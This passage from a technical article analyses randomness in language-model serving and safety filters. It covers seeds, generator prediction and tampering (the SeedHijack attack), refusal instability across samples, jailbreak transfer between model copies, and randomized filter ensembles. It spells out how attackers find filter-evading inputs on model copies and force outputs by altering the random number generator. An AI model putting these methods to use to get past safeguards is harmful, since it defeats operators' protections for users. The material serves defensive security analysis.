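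Deterministic generation is slower because the software can no longer use the fastest arrangement for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, then built the method into its own program and reduced the average slowdown to 34%. In LMSYS's hardest test, 50 trials produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

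vLLM, the other widely used open-source server, also has a deterministic mode, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes as in beta and off by default. The mode supports many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, whereas an earlier version of the document listed only recent NVIDIA data-centre models. The developers have verified it on dozens of models, including several from the Qwen and Llama families and gpt-oss-20b, on which OpenAI based its gpt-oss-safeguard-20B filter. It also works above temperature zero if the request specifies a seed.

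Operators should test on their own machines whether outputs can be reproduced exactly. *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compared ordinary generation with a faster method in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them in groups. The outputs should have matched because batch invariance was on and the temperature was zero. They sometimes differed on NVIDIA's L4 processors, but the test passed on other hardware.

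Deterministic serving lets an operator who records the random numbers reproduce any answer while investigating an incident. It also makes replay easier for an attacker who knows everything else, but that is a poor reason to avoid it. If the random numbers are secret and new for every request, the attacker still can't tell which token the server will pick.

### Interfaces that accept a seed

Some commercial services let the user supply the seed. OpenAI introduced the option in November 2023 for two models. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised only "(mostly) consistent outputs". The company also began returning a code called a system fingerprint, which changes when OpenAI alters its servers in a way that could affect the answer.

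OpenAI has since archived that guide, and seed support has become less consistent. Users in a 2025 forum thread, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, report that GPT-4.1 accepts a seed through the older Chat Completions interface but not through the newer Responses interface. OpenAI recommends Responses for new projects in *Create chat completion*, its current reference for Chat Completions, and warns that parameters may work with some models but not others. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, gives an example that uses a seed with GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7. A developer therefore has to check whether a seed works with the particular model and interface.

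Choosing the seed helps an attacker fairly little if the model is closed, because they can't run the model themselves to find a good seed. They may still be able to repeat a success they found on the live system.

Letting users set the seed is much more dangerous with an open-weight model. vLLM and SGLang both accept a seed with each request, so an operator who installs one of them and passes users' settings through unchanged lets the attacker choose the random numbers. The attacker can then search on a copy of the model for an input and a seed that work together. In the three-token example, they would send 8 as the seed. This is worse than level 5 in the earlier table, where the attacker knows the random bits but doesn't choose them.

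The simplest remedy is to ignore the user's seed in any part of the system that makes a security decision. If customers need repeatable answers, the operator can combine their seed with a secret key, using a cryptographic function designed for this, and seed the generator with the result. The same request then gives the same answer, but nobody without the key can work out the actual seed. This method adds a secret but no fresh randomness, so an input that passes once will pass again.

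### Why server noise isn't a defence

There are good reasons not to rely on rounding differences to prevent a replay, even though they can change a model's output. Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers to one question without using any random numbers.

Rounding usually leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and rounding moves its scores by at most 0.001. The filter may sometimes block an input that scores 0.4995, so the attacker keeps searching until they find one that scores 0.4, which passes every time. In a chat model, if rounding shifts the boundary between "Sorry" and "Sure" by 0.0001, it changes the first token for only about one value of u in 10,000. The Feynman answers varied so much because each had 1,000 chances to diverge, but a refusal often begins within the first few tokens.

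Operators usually haven't measured the rounding noise. An operator who draws secret random bits can calculate or test how often the defense will block a given input. Rounding noise, however, depends on the processor, the software version, and the length and number of other people's prompts arriving at the same time. A measurement may be wrong after an update, and switching on batch invariance would remove most of the noise.

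The attacker may also be able to influence the batch size. They can send their request at four in the morning, when batches are probably small, or send many harmless requests to make the batches larger. They can also run their copy of the model at several batch sizes and keep only the inputs that pass at all of them. Secret random bits don't have this weakness, because the time of day and the number of users don't affect them.

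### Predicting a generator

An attacker predicts a random number generator when they work out its future numbers without breaking into anything. This can take them from level 4 to level 5.

The easiest way to reproduce exact outputs is to guess the seed. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examined how popular machine learning software chooses seeds and found some defaults that are easy to guess. Keras starts from the fixed text "global_seed". TensorFlow Federated, which trains models on data held by many separate users, takes the seed for its privacy-protecting noise from the clock, in microseconds. Someone who can narrow the server's start time to a ten-second window has only 10 million possible seeds to try, which a computer can do quickly. PyTorch normally gets its seed from the operating system's supply of unpredictable data, though on 32-bit Windows it uses the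 clock.

Even if the seed is well chosen, an attacker can try to work out the generator's state from its earlier outputs. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that 624 consecutive outputs are enough to reconstruct the entire state of the Mersenne Twister, a common generator.

A chat model's user sees tokens instead of those outputs, and each token reveals only which interval u fell in. In the three-token example, each choice reveals about 1.2 bits on average, while 624 full outputs of 32 bits contain 19,968 bits. The attacker would need more than 16,000 tokens to learn as much, and would also need the weights to work out the intervals. Other users' requests might use some of the random numbers in between. A short seed removes much of this protection, because around 30 tokens could contain enough information to identify a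 seed with only 32 unknown bits.

PyTorch (2020) explained that it used the Mersenne Twister generator on ordinary processors and Philox on NVIDIA graphics processors, and that neither is suitable for cryptography. Its current documentation still describes the NVIDIA generator as Philox-based, and Prabhu et al. found the same division. You et al. say PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister and Dahiya et al. say it uses Philox, so each is half right. Operators generally serve large models on graphics processors, so the Mersenne Twister's 624-output weakness often won't apply.

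Philox avoids that weakness, but *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) reports practical attacks that require few resources, both on Philox and on Threefry, the default in Google's JAX library. *Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator* (Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage, 2020) had already described an attack on the family of generators that includes PCG64, NumPy's default. Dahiya and colleagues nevertheless call PCG64 cryptographically secure, apparently because it passes NIST's statistical tests. Those tests look for patterns such as too many ones, and they can't establish that an expert who knows the algorithm will be unable to predict its output.

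### Controlling a generator

An attacker controls a random number generator when they replace or alter it so that it produces the numbers they want. That normally requires access to the operator's software, perhaps through a tampered library that the operator unknowingly installs. Two results about randomness in AI assume this kind of access, so they don't show that outsiders can predict an untouched generator.

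Dahiya and colleagues attacked *randomised smoothing*, a method that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. It can also issue a certificate, a distance R within which no change to the image should alter that answer. With two possible classes, the formula is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the probability of the most common answer and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

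The certificate is valid only if the noise follows a normal distribution. Dahiya and colleagues altered NumPy's generator to produce lopsided noise and tested it on 500 small photographs. In the worst case, the certified distance was 81 times too large. Among images whose predicted class stayed the same, 18% had certificates more than twice as large as they should have been, and about a quarter had certificates that were too small.

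The formula shows how such a large error can occur. With σ at 0.25, as in the experiment, a true p of 0.51 gives an R of about 0.006. If the altered noise makes p look like 0.98, R becomes 0.51, about 80 times as large. The largest ratios may therefore come from images that had almost no certified protection to begin with.

The 81-fold attack failed NIST's frequency test in all 1,000 runs on sequences of a million bits. A milder version, whose largest error was 18-fold, was harder to detect because its pass rates fell noticeably only on sequences longer than about 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for the relevant tests is 100 bits.

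SeedHijack, an attack by You et al., applies the same idea to language models. The attacker has altered the generator inside the server and can see the probabilities before the software picks a token. To force a particular token, the altered generator returns a u inside that token's interval. In the earlier example, it could return 0.95 to make the model output "Well".

The attack produced the exact intended text in 538 of 540 trials on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and in every trial on four newer models with up to 7 billion weights. In the two failures, the intended token had a probability below one in 10 million, so the range of random values that would select it was too narrow for the computer's number format. Safety training made no difference because it changes the model's probabilities, and the attacker interferes after the model has computed them.

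The success rate is high because the attacker already has so much control. Someone who can alter the generator inside a running server may well be able to alter the answer directly. You et al. argue that their method is harder to detect because it leaves the weights and probabilities untouched. A check on the weights would miss it, but an operator who logs the probability of each chosen token might notice a long run of extremely unlikely ones.

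### What a secure generator can fix

A random number generator is *cryptographically secure* if nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can predict its next bit noticeably better than by guessing, even after seeing all the earlier bits. Operating systems provide one by collecting unpredictable physical data, such as the timing of hardware events, and feeding it into a cipher or similar function that produces as many bits as programs request.

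Machine learning libraries avoid such generators mainly because they are slower, and training can use enormous quantities of random numbers, but a defender needs very few. At 64 bits per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens uses 8,000 bytes, which an operating system can supply almost instantly. Alich and colleagues propose a secure replacement for Philox that they say has a negligible effect on AI workloads overall. PyTorch's own secure add-on, torchcsprng, is less attractive. Prabhu and colleagues found that nobody had updated it since 2021 and that it needs changes to work with newer versions of PyTorch.

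A secure generator prevents an attacker from working out future numbers from past ones. It doesn't help if the seed is easy to guess, because the attacker can run the same generator from each of the 10 million possible starting times. The seed should come from the operating system and contain at least 128 unpredictable bits. An operator shouldn't ask a language model to invent it, since passwords written by models can be predictable. If an operator copies a running server and both machines start from the same saved state, they will produce the same random numbers until one of them gets a new seed.

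A secure generator does not stop SeedHijack either, as You and colleagues acknowledge, because an attacker who has altered the software can ignore the generator's output. They recommend a hardware device that derives random numbers from quantum effects, and the attack failed in all 100 trials with it. But their server read the numbers from a file of 50 million values prepared in advance. An attacker who can tamper with the generator might also be able to read that file or change the code that uses it. Checking the origin and integrity of every library would address the problem more directly.

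A secure generator also doesn't change the model's probabilities. In the three-token example, the model starts with "Sure" about one time in four whether or not anyone can predict u, so an attacker who can keep sending the same request doesn't need to predict u to get that opening.

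## Measuring how predictable refusals are

A defender that makes random choices may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Its *block probability* for an input is the chance that it stops that input on a single attempt. In the three-token example, the model began with "Sorry" about two times in three, so its block probability would be about 67% if the first word always determined whether it refused. A real model can start to refuse and then answer, or the reverse, so the practical way to measure block probability is to send the input many times and count the refusals.

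Suppose an operator sends a request 20 times, with new random numbers each time, and the defender blocks it 17 times. The estimate is 85%, but 20 attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. The *Wilson interval* turns a count into a range of plausible values and works well even when the probability is close to 0 or 100%. For k blocks in n attempts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

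(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 17 blocks in 20 attempts, this gives 64% to 95%. When the defender blocks every attempt, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), which is 84% after 20 attempts and reaches 99% after about 380.

### Why the average hides the weak inputs

Two filters each screen the same 1,000 malicious messages. Filter A blocks each message 90% of the time. Filter B always blocks 900 of them and never blocks the other 100. Both have an average block probability of 90%, but an attacker with a copy of filter B can run each message once, find the 100 that pass, and get through the live filter on the first attempt. Searching with a copy of filter A doesn't help, because every message has the same 10% chance of passing.

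Real models fall somewhere between the two. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread across requests with a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Fitted to counts of successes and failures from 100 attempts per request, the curve predicted the success rate over 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. The spread can also change which attack ranks higher as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

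Models have a small chance of complying with many requests that they seem to refuse reliably. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models, once at temperature 0 and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.

| Model | Harmful answer at temperature zero | At least one in 10,000 samples |
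|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and over so many samples even rare errors by the judge can distort the result. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of requests as having a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's refusals.

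Anyone with the weights can estimate these small probabilities from fewer samples. Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. An answer that the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write than the altered one counted as a thousandth of a success. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Operators can use it to find weak inputs before release, as can attackers who have a copy of the model afterwards.

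The attacker can change the wording too. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that two GPT-4-series models refused more than 94% of slightly reworded requests, yet about a third of the original requests had at least one rewording that was not refused.

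If an input is picked from a long list because it was blocked least often, its measured block rate will tend to be lower than its true block probability. For example, if 1,000 inputs all have a block probability of 90% and the attacker tries each 20 times, at least one will probably pass seven or more times, giving it a measured block rate of 65% or less. Choosing inputs with one set of samples and measuring them again with a new set corrects this bias.

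### Larsen's study of refusal stability

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how often changing the seed or temperature alters whether a model refuses a harmful request. Larsen gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, without adding jailbreak text. Each model answered every request under 20 settings (four temperatures with five seeds each), giving 70,080 responses in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

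Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 settings. Some of that comes from changing the temperature, so Larsen also counted the requests whose label changed between seeds at a single temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
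| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Even at temperature 1, at least three quarters of requests got the same label with all five seeds. Labels changed at temperature 0 partly because of rounding on the server and partly because of the judge.

Many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. On average across the models, 24.9% of requests changed label, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals and to 17.8% when Larsen counted them as compliance. An operator has to decide which count fits the threat, because a partial answer may be useless to someone who wants working malware but useful to someone who wants a few facts.

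The instability was also concentrated in one topic. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests, 20% of misinformation requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword afterwards, so the categories are rough. Still, the overall figure is a poor guide for a company that mainly worries about cyberattacks, because much of the instability comes from copyright requests.

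#### How much of the variation came from the judge

Larsen isolated the judge's errors using requests that produced exactly the same text with all five seeds at temperature zero. Any difference in their labels had to come from the judge. The labels differed for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature zero therefore came from the judge, and the true number may be higher because the check only covers identical texts. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it less consistent.

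Different judges also disagree with each other. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same label to 89.1% of the responses that both assessed. Their *kappa* was 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 50 requests and found that different evaluation procedures gave sharply different success rates for the same answers.

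Judges agree much more on whether a model refused than on whether its response was unsafe compliance. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges had a kappa of about 0.95 on refusal for responses from both Gemini and DeepSeek, but their kappa on unsafe compliance was only 0.47 for Gemini and 0.21 for DeepSeek. An operator should therefore record refusals as the main measurement and assess separately how harmful the other answers are.

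#### How far a single test can be trusted

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the label from one run with the majority label from all five seeds at the same temperature. They agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. With three runs, agreement at temperature 1 rose to 94.8%. Across all 20 settings, a single run matched the majority 92.5% of the time.

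These percentages make refusals look somewhat more predictable than they are, because the single run is also one of the five that determine the majority. A majority label also hides how often the model answers a request, which is what matters most to an attacker. A request that the model refuses three times and answers twice counts as a refusal, although the model answers it 40% of the time.

### What a copy predicts without the seed

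The study ran four models on 876 requests, 20 times each. In about 87% of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model never fully complied. An attacker with a copy of the model can learn which requests it consistently fails to fulfill by running each a few times with any seed. For these requests, the model's training provides the protection, and keeping the seed secret adds almost nothing.

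In the other 454 combinations, the model complied at least once. The expected number of tries before the first full compliance had a median of two, and was five or fewer for 69% of the combinations. An attacker can retry these requests, so they don't need the seed either. The figures leave out requests with a success rate of, say, one in 1,000, because 20 runs would usually miss them.

A secret seed makes the most difference when the block probability is high but below 100% and the attacker gets few attempts. Larsen's results suggest that a minority of plain requests to these models are in that range, but an attacker who searches using a copy of the model will look for inputs that are blocked much less often.

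A less exact copy can still identify many of the same weak inputs. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, built 150 models with a billion weights each and drew 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They then compared the share of responses in which two models didn't refuse, prompt by prompt, using a correlation in which 1 means that the two patterns match perfectly:

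| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained model, with safety training in a different order | 0.984 |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining run nor the data | 0.779 |

An attacker who starts from the same pretrained model as the operator may therefore be able to predict very well which prompts work. This is a concern for the travel company that fine-tuned a public Qwen model, though its extra training changed more than the order of the examples. The strongest prompts carried over even between unrelated models. When Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, a model with different pretraining and data still answered them 92% as often. The single best attack template carried over less reliably, remaining the best in only 27% of model pairs after a new pretraining run on the same data.

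### Measurements on larger models

Larsen's models are small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones might be more or less consistent. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models of up to 27 billion weights at a temperature of 2. The models refused in 84% to 98% of samples for prompts they had refused at temperature zero. But for 14.5% to 38% of those prompts, at least one of ten samples was a coherent answer that didn't refuse.

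Their remedy is to run the model briefly at temperature zero, return that answer if it is a refusal, and otherwise discard it and sample normally. This raised the average share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%. It makes retrying much less useful, but it also makes refusals easier to predict, because attackers with the weights can run the same check themselves.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 15 plainly harmful biology requests to 19 models, most of them leading ones, five times each at a temperature of 0.7. Seven models refused all 75 times: four versions of Claude, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. Three others refused only once in 75 tries, which is nearly as predictable. For a model that refused all 75 times, the Wilson interval for its refusal rate across the whole set starts at 95.1%. But for any one request, five refusals in a row are consistent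 with a refusal probability as low as 57%.

Results for borderline requests are more mixed. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) took requests that six commercial models had refused, excluding the most harmful category, and repeated each request four more times. The share of requests that got both refusals and answers was 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures depend heavily on how disagreements between the judges are handled. Under other defensible rules, GPT-5.6 Sol's share ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, so the comparison between models means little.

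Jordan also recorded which part of the system had refused. In the first round, 50.1% of Claude Opus 5's refusals came from a separate filter that stopped the request before or during the answer. In Weidener and colleagues' test, every Claude refusal of the 15 harmful requests also came from content filtering. An attacker who had such a model's leaked weights but not its filters could measure the model accurately and still badly mispredict what the live system refuses.

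Agents carry out tasks in many steps, so their behavior has more chances to vary between runs. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3% of cases in a single run and 8% at least once in five runs; for GPT-4o, the figures were 23% and 42%. *BARC-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra avoided safety violations in all five attempts on 72.7% of 110 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 37.3%. Both tests measure whether an agent acts safely rather than whether it refuses, but they suggest that newer and larger models can still behave inconsistently.

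### When the copy has the wrong prompt

An attacker may have the right weights but not the system prompt. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how much a prompt can affect a model's resistance to jailbreaks. An *operational state* is the condition that earlier context puts a model in, such as a role or a personality.

The team took 50 harmful requests and turned each into an attack on a model with no system prompt. It then sent exactly the same attacks to the same model with each of five system prompts, which described personalities such as an agreeable or a conscientious one. None of the prompts mentioned safety. The team tested seven open models of 7 to 13 billion weights with three attack methods, called PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN. The main tests used temperature zero, but the prompt also changed success rates at the other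 temperatures the team tried. These are some of the results at temperature zero:

| Model and attack | No system prompt | Lowest with a personality | Highest with a personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, LAA | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B, LAA | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN | 54% | 2% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LAA | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Vicuna 7B, LAA | 96% | 94% | 98% |

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than with no prompt. No personality was consistently safe or dangerous. The conscientious personality raised LAA's success rate against Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%, but did not change AutoDAN's success rate. Ordinary job descriptions also had large effects. Against Llama 2 13B, LAA succeeded 64% of the time when the prompt described a philosophy tutor and 4% when it described a performance engineer.

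The most dramatic result may not generalise, because LAA never succeeded against Llama 2 7B on two other sets of harmful requests, with or without a personality. Several other models did vary on those sets. Without an attack, no model complied with any of the original 50 requests in any state, so the prompts changed how models responded to attacks, not whether they refused plain requests.

Weidener and colleagues found that the system prompt can also affect how often larger models refuse plain requests. They tried four alternative system prompts on five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

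Applying Park and colleagues' results to an attacker with the wrong prompt is an inference, because they didn't study stolen or downloaded weights. Such an attacker is in much the same position as the team was, because they prepare an attack under one prompt and use it under another. The success rates the attacker measures could be too high or too low. An attack that works 54% of the time on their copy might work 2% of the time on the real system, and they might discard another that would have worked there 58% of the time.

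A hidden prompt therefore makes the copy less reliable, but the defender can't depend on it for protection, since the real prompt may happen to help the attack. The attacker can also test each candidate under many plausible prompts and keep those that pass under all of them. Kanwat's wrong guesses at Shieldstral's question suggest this is realistic. Guessing the prompt's general meaning may also help. When Park and colleagues reworded each personality ten times, the personalities kept the same order from most to least vulnerable, although the attack success rate against the agreeable one rose from 6% to an average of 18.4%.

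### What to record

The operator knows the real prompt and can avoid this uncertainty by testing the whole deployed system, including its filters, at the temperature that customers use. The same inputs should also go through the best copy an attacker could plausibly have. With 100 attempts on each, the record for three inputs might look like this:

| Input | Blocked by deployed system | 95% interval | Blocked by copy | 95% interval |
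|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% | 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |
| B | 83 of 100 | 74% to 89% | 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| C | 96 of 100 | 90% to 98% | 41 of 100 | 32% to 51% |

The copy predicts the deployed system well on inputs A and B. On input C, an attacker relying on the copy would expect to succeed more than half the time, when the real rate is 4%. Input B deserves attention first, because it often gets through and the attacker can find that out in private.

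The operator should report two measures of agreement over a larger set of inputs. The first is the correlation between the two columns of block probabilities. Random variation lowers this correlation even when the systems are identical, so Chang and colleagues measured how well two halves of each model's samples matched and corrected for the difference. The second is the transfer rate from the inventory, computed here on the tenth of inputs that pass the copy most often.

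The record should also include the judge, the rule for partial answers, the part of the system that blocked each attempt, and the versions of the model, prompt and filters. Repeating some measurements without changing anything also helps. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) did this at temperature zero and found that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed between runs, so a difference of that size between a copy and the deployed system may be only noise.

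## Calculating what private randomness can add

Suppose an operator has two content filters, A and B, and an attacker with copies of both has prepared two versions of a malicious message. Attack *a* passes filter A, but filter B blocks it. Attack *b* passes filter B, but filter A blocks it. The operator runs only one filter on each message, so the attacker's chances depend on how the operator picks it:

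| How the operator picks the filter | Success on the first attempt | Within two attempts | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows which one will run | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One secret random choice, kept for good | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A fresh secret coin toss for each message | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |

In the first case, the attacker sends the matching attack. A coin toss that the attacker can predict is no better, because they know which filter will run.

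A fresh, secret coin toss halves the attacker's chance of success on the first attempt. Choosing between *a* and *b* doesn't help, since each passes exactly half the time. But if the attacker can try ten times, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so at least one succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The coin also has to be fair. If the operator uses filter A for 70% of messages, the attacker can send attack *a* and succeed 70% of the time.

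A secret choice that the operator makes only once is weaker. The attacker sends *a* and then *b*, and one of them must pass. If the attacker can see which one passed, they know which filter is running and can keep using that attack until the operator switches filters.

None of these arrangements stops an attack that passes both filters. An attacker with copies of both can search for such an attack in private, discarding every candidate that either filter blocks. This may be much harder than finding *a* and *b* separately, or only slightly harder, depending on how similar the filters' mistakes are.

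### Success over many attempts

The same arithmetic works for any block probability p. If the defender draws fresh random bits for each attempt, it blocks all N attempts with probability p^N, so the attacker gets through at least once with probability 1 − p^N.

| Block probability | Success in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | Attempts needed for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 7 |
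| 90% | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | 44 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 4,603 |

The last column is ln(0.01)/ln(p), rounded up. Dividing the chance of passing by ten makes the attacker send about ten times as many messages.

The formula requires the block probability for the particular input, not the average over many inputs. Suppose a defender always blocks half of all malicious messages and blocks each of the others 80% of the time. If an attacker picks a message at random and tries it ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 45%, because repetition doesn't help with messages that are always blocked. Using the average block probability of 90% in the formula would give 65%.

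Repetition also matters when comparing the two earlier filters that each block 90% of malicious messages on average, one by chance and the other by always blocking the same nine in ten:

| What the attacker does | Success against the random filter | Success against the deterministic filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one message ten times, without a copy | 65% | 10% |
| Sends ten different messages, without a copy | 65% | About 65% |
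| Searches on a copy, then sends one message | 10% | 100% |
| Searches on a copy, then sends that message ten times | 65% | 100% |

Randomness hurts the operator in the first row, because repeating a blocked message never works against a deterministic filter. It makes no difference in the second row. It helps only against an attacker with a copy. If the filter were deterministic, that attacker would need about ten private tries to find a message it lets through.

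Against the random filter, the same attacker has an average of nine messages blocked before one gets through, and the operator can see all the blocked messages. This helps only if the operator acts on them, for example by suspending the account. The example also favors the random filter, because it assumes that each message has at least a 90% chance of being blocked.

### When mixing filters helps

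Researchers have worked out when a random choice between several classifiers beats always using the best one. They measure a classifier's *adversarial risk*, the share of inputs it gets wrong when an attacker may make one small change to each. If the classifier makes random choices, the attacker picks the change with the best average chance of success, and only one attempt counts.

In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023), Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues compare the situation in which randomization helps to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player always loses. A group of classifiers is in this situation when an attacker can fool each of them but can't fool all of them with the same change.

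The *matching penny gap* measures how much this helps. For each input, it is the share of classifiers that the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single change fools at once. Each classifier counts in proportion to how often the defender picks it. The team proved that:

risk of the mixture = average risk of its classifiers − average gap

An attacker can always fool filter A or filter B when it is used alone, so each has a risk of 100%. No single input fools both, so a mixture that picks one of them at random has a risk of 50%, and the gap is 50 percentage points. If the operator had 100 such filters, each with a weakness that none of the others shared, the risk would be 1%, and the attacker would need 459 attempts to be 99% sure of success.

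A mixture beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the average risk and the best member's risk. The gap is zero if, for example, an operator randomly switches one filter's cut-off score between 0.3 and 0.5. Any message that scores low enough to pass at 0.3 also passes at 0.5, so an attacker doesn't need a different message for each version. Switching randomly between these cut-offs therefore can't have a lower risk than using the best fixed one.

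In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) proved when choosing randomly between two classifiers lowers adversarial risk. Let η₁ and η₂ be the adversarial risks of the two classifiers, and let m be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool each classifier separately but not both with the same change. Mixing helps exactly when m is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best mixture is then 50/50, and its risk is (η₁ + η₂ − m)/2. Otherwise the operator should always use the classifier with the lower adversarial risk.

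Suppose an attacker can evade each of two filters on 60% of malicious messages, and m is 40%. Mixing the filters evenly reduces the risk from 60% to 40%. If the second filter's risk is 90% instead, the mixture's risk is 55%, only slightly below the 60% risk of the first filter alone. If m also falls to 20%, the mixture's risk rises to 65%, so the operator would do better to use the first filter alone.

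With more than two classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag give limits instead of an exact formula. If η₁ to η_M are the risks of M classifiers, from lowest to highest, the risk of any mixture satisfies:

min(η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3, …, η_M/M) ≤ risk ≤ η_M

The upper limit means that a mixture is never worse than its worst member. A deterministic ensemble that averages the classifiers' scores has no such guarantee. The lower limit allows large gains. Ten filters that each have a risk of 60% could in principle form a mixture with a risk of 6%, provided no attack fools more than one of them.

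Real classifiers fall far short of that limit because attacks transfer between them. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four image classifiers one after another, using attacks on the mixture so far to train each new one. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the mixture labelled 52.1% of attacked images correctly, compared with 48.7% for a single classifier also trained on attacks. If all four had been as robust as that one and had shared no weaknesses, the limit would have been about 87%. Language models seem to have the same problem, since Chang and colleagues found that the strongest jailbreak prompts transferred even between unrelated models.

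### Replacing the coin with a rule

The operator with filters A and B could also run both on every message and block anything that either one flags. This stops attacks *a* and *b* every time, but it adds the filters' false alarms together. Suppose each filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and they never flag the same ones:

| Rule | Attack *a* or *b* gets through | Harmless messages blocked |
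|---|---|---|
| Toss a fresh coin to pick one filter | 50% | 2% |
| Block if either filter flags the message | 0% | 4% |
| Block only if both filters flag it | 100% | 0% |

Both figures for the coin are exactly halfway between those for the two fixed rules. So however the operator weighs attacks against false alarms, one of the fixed rules does at least as well as the coin.

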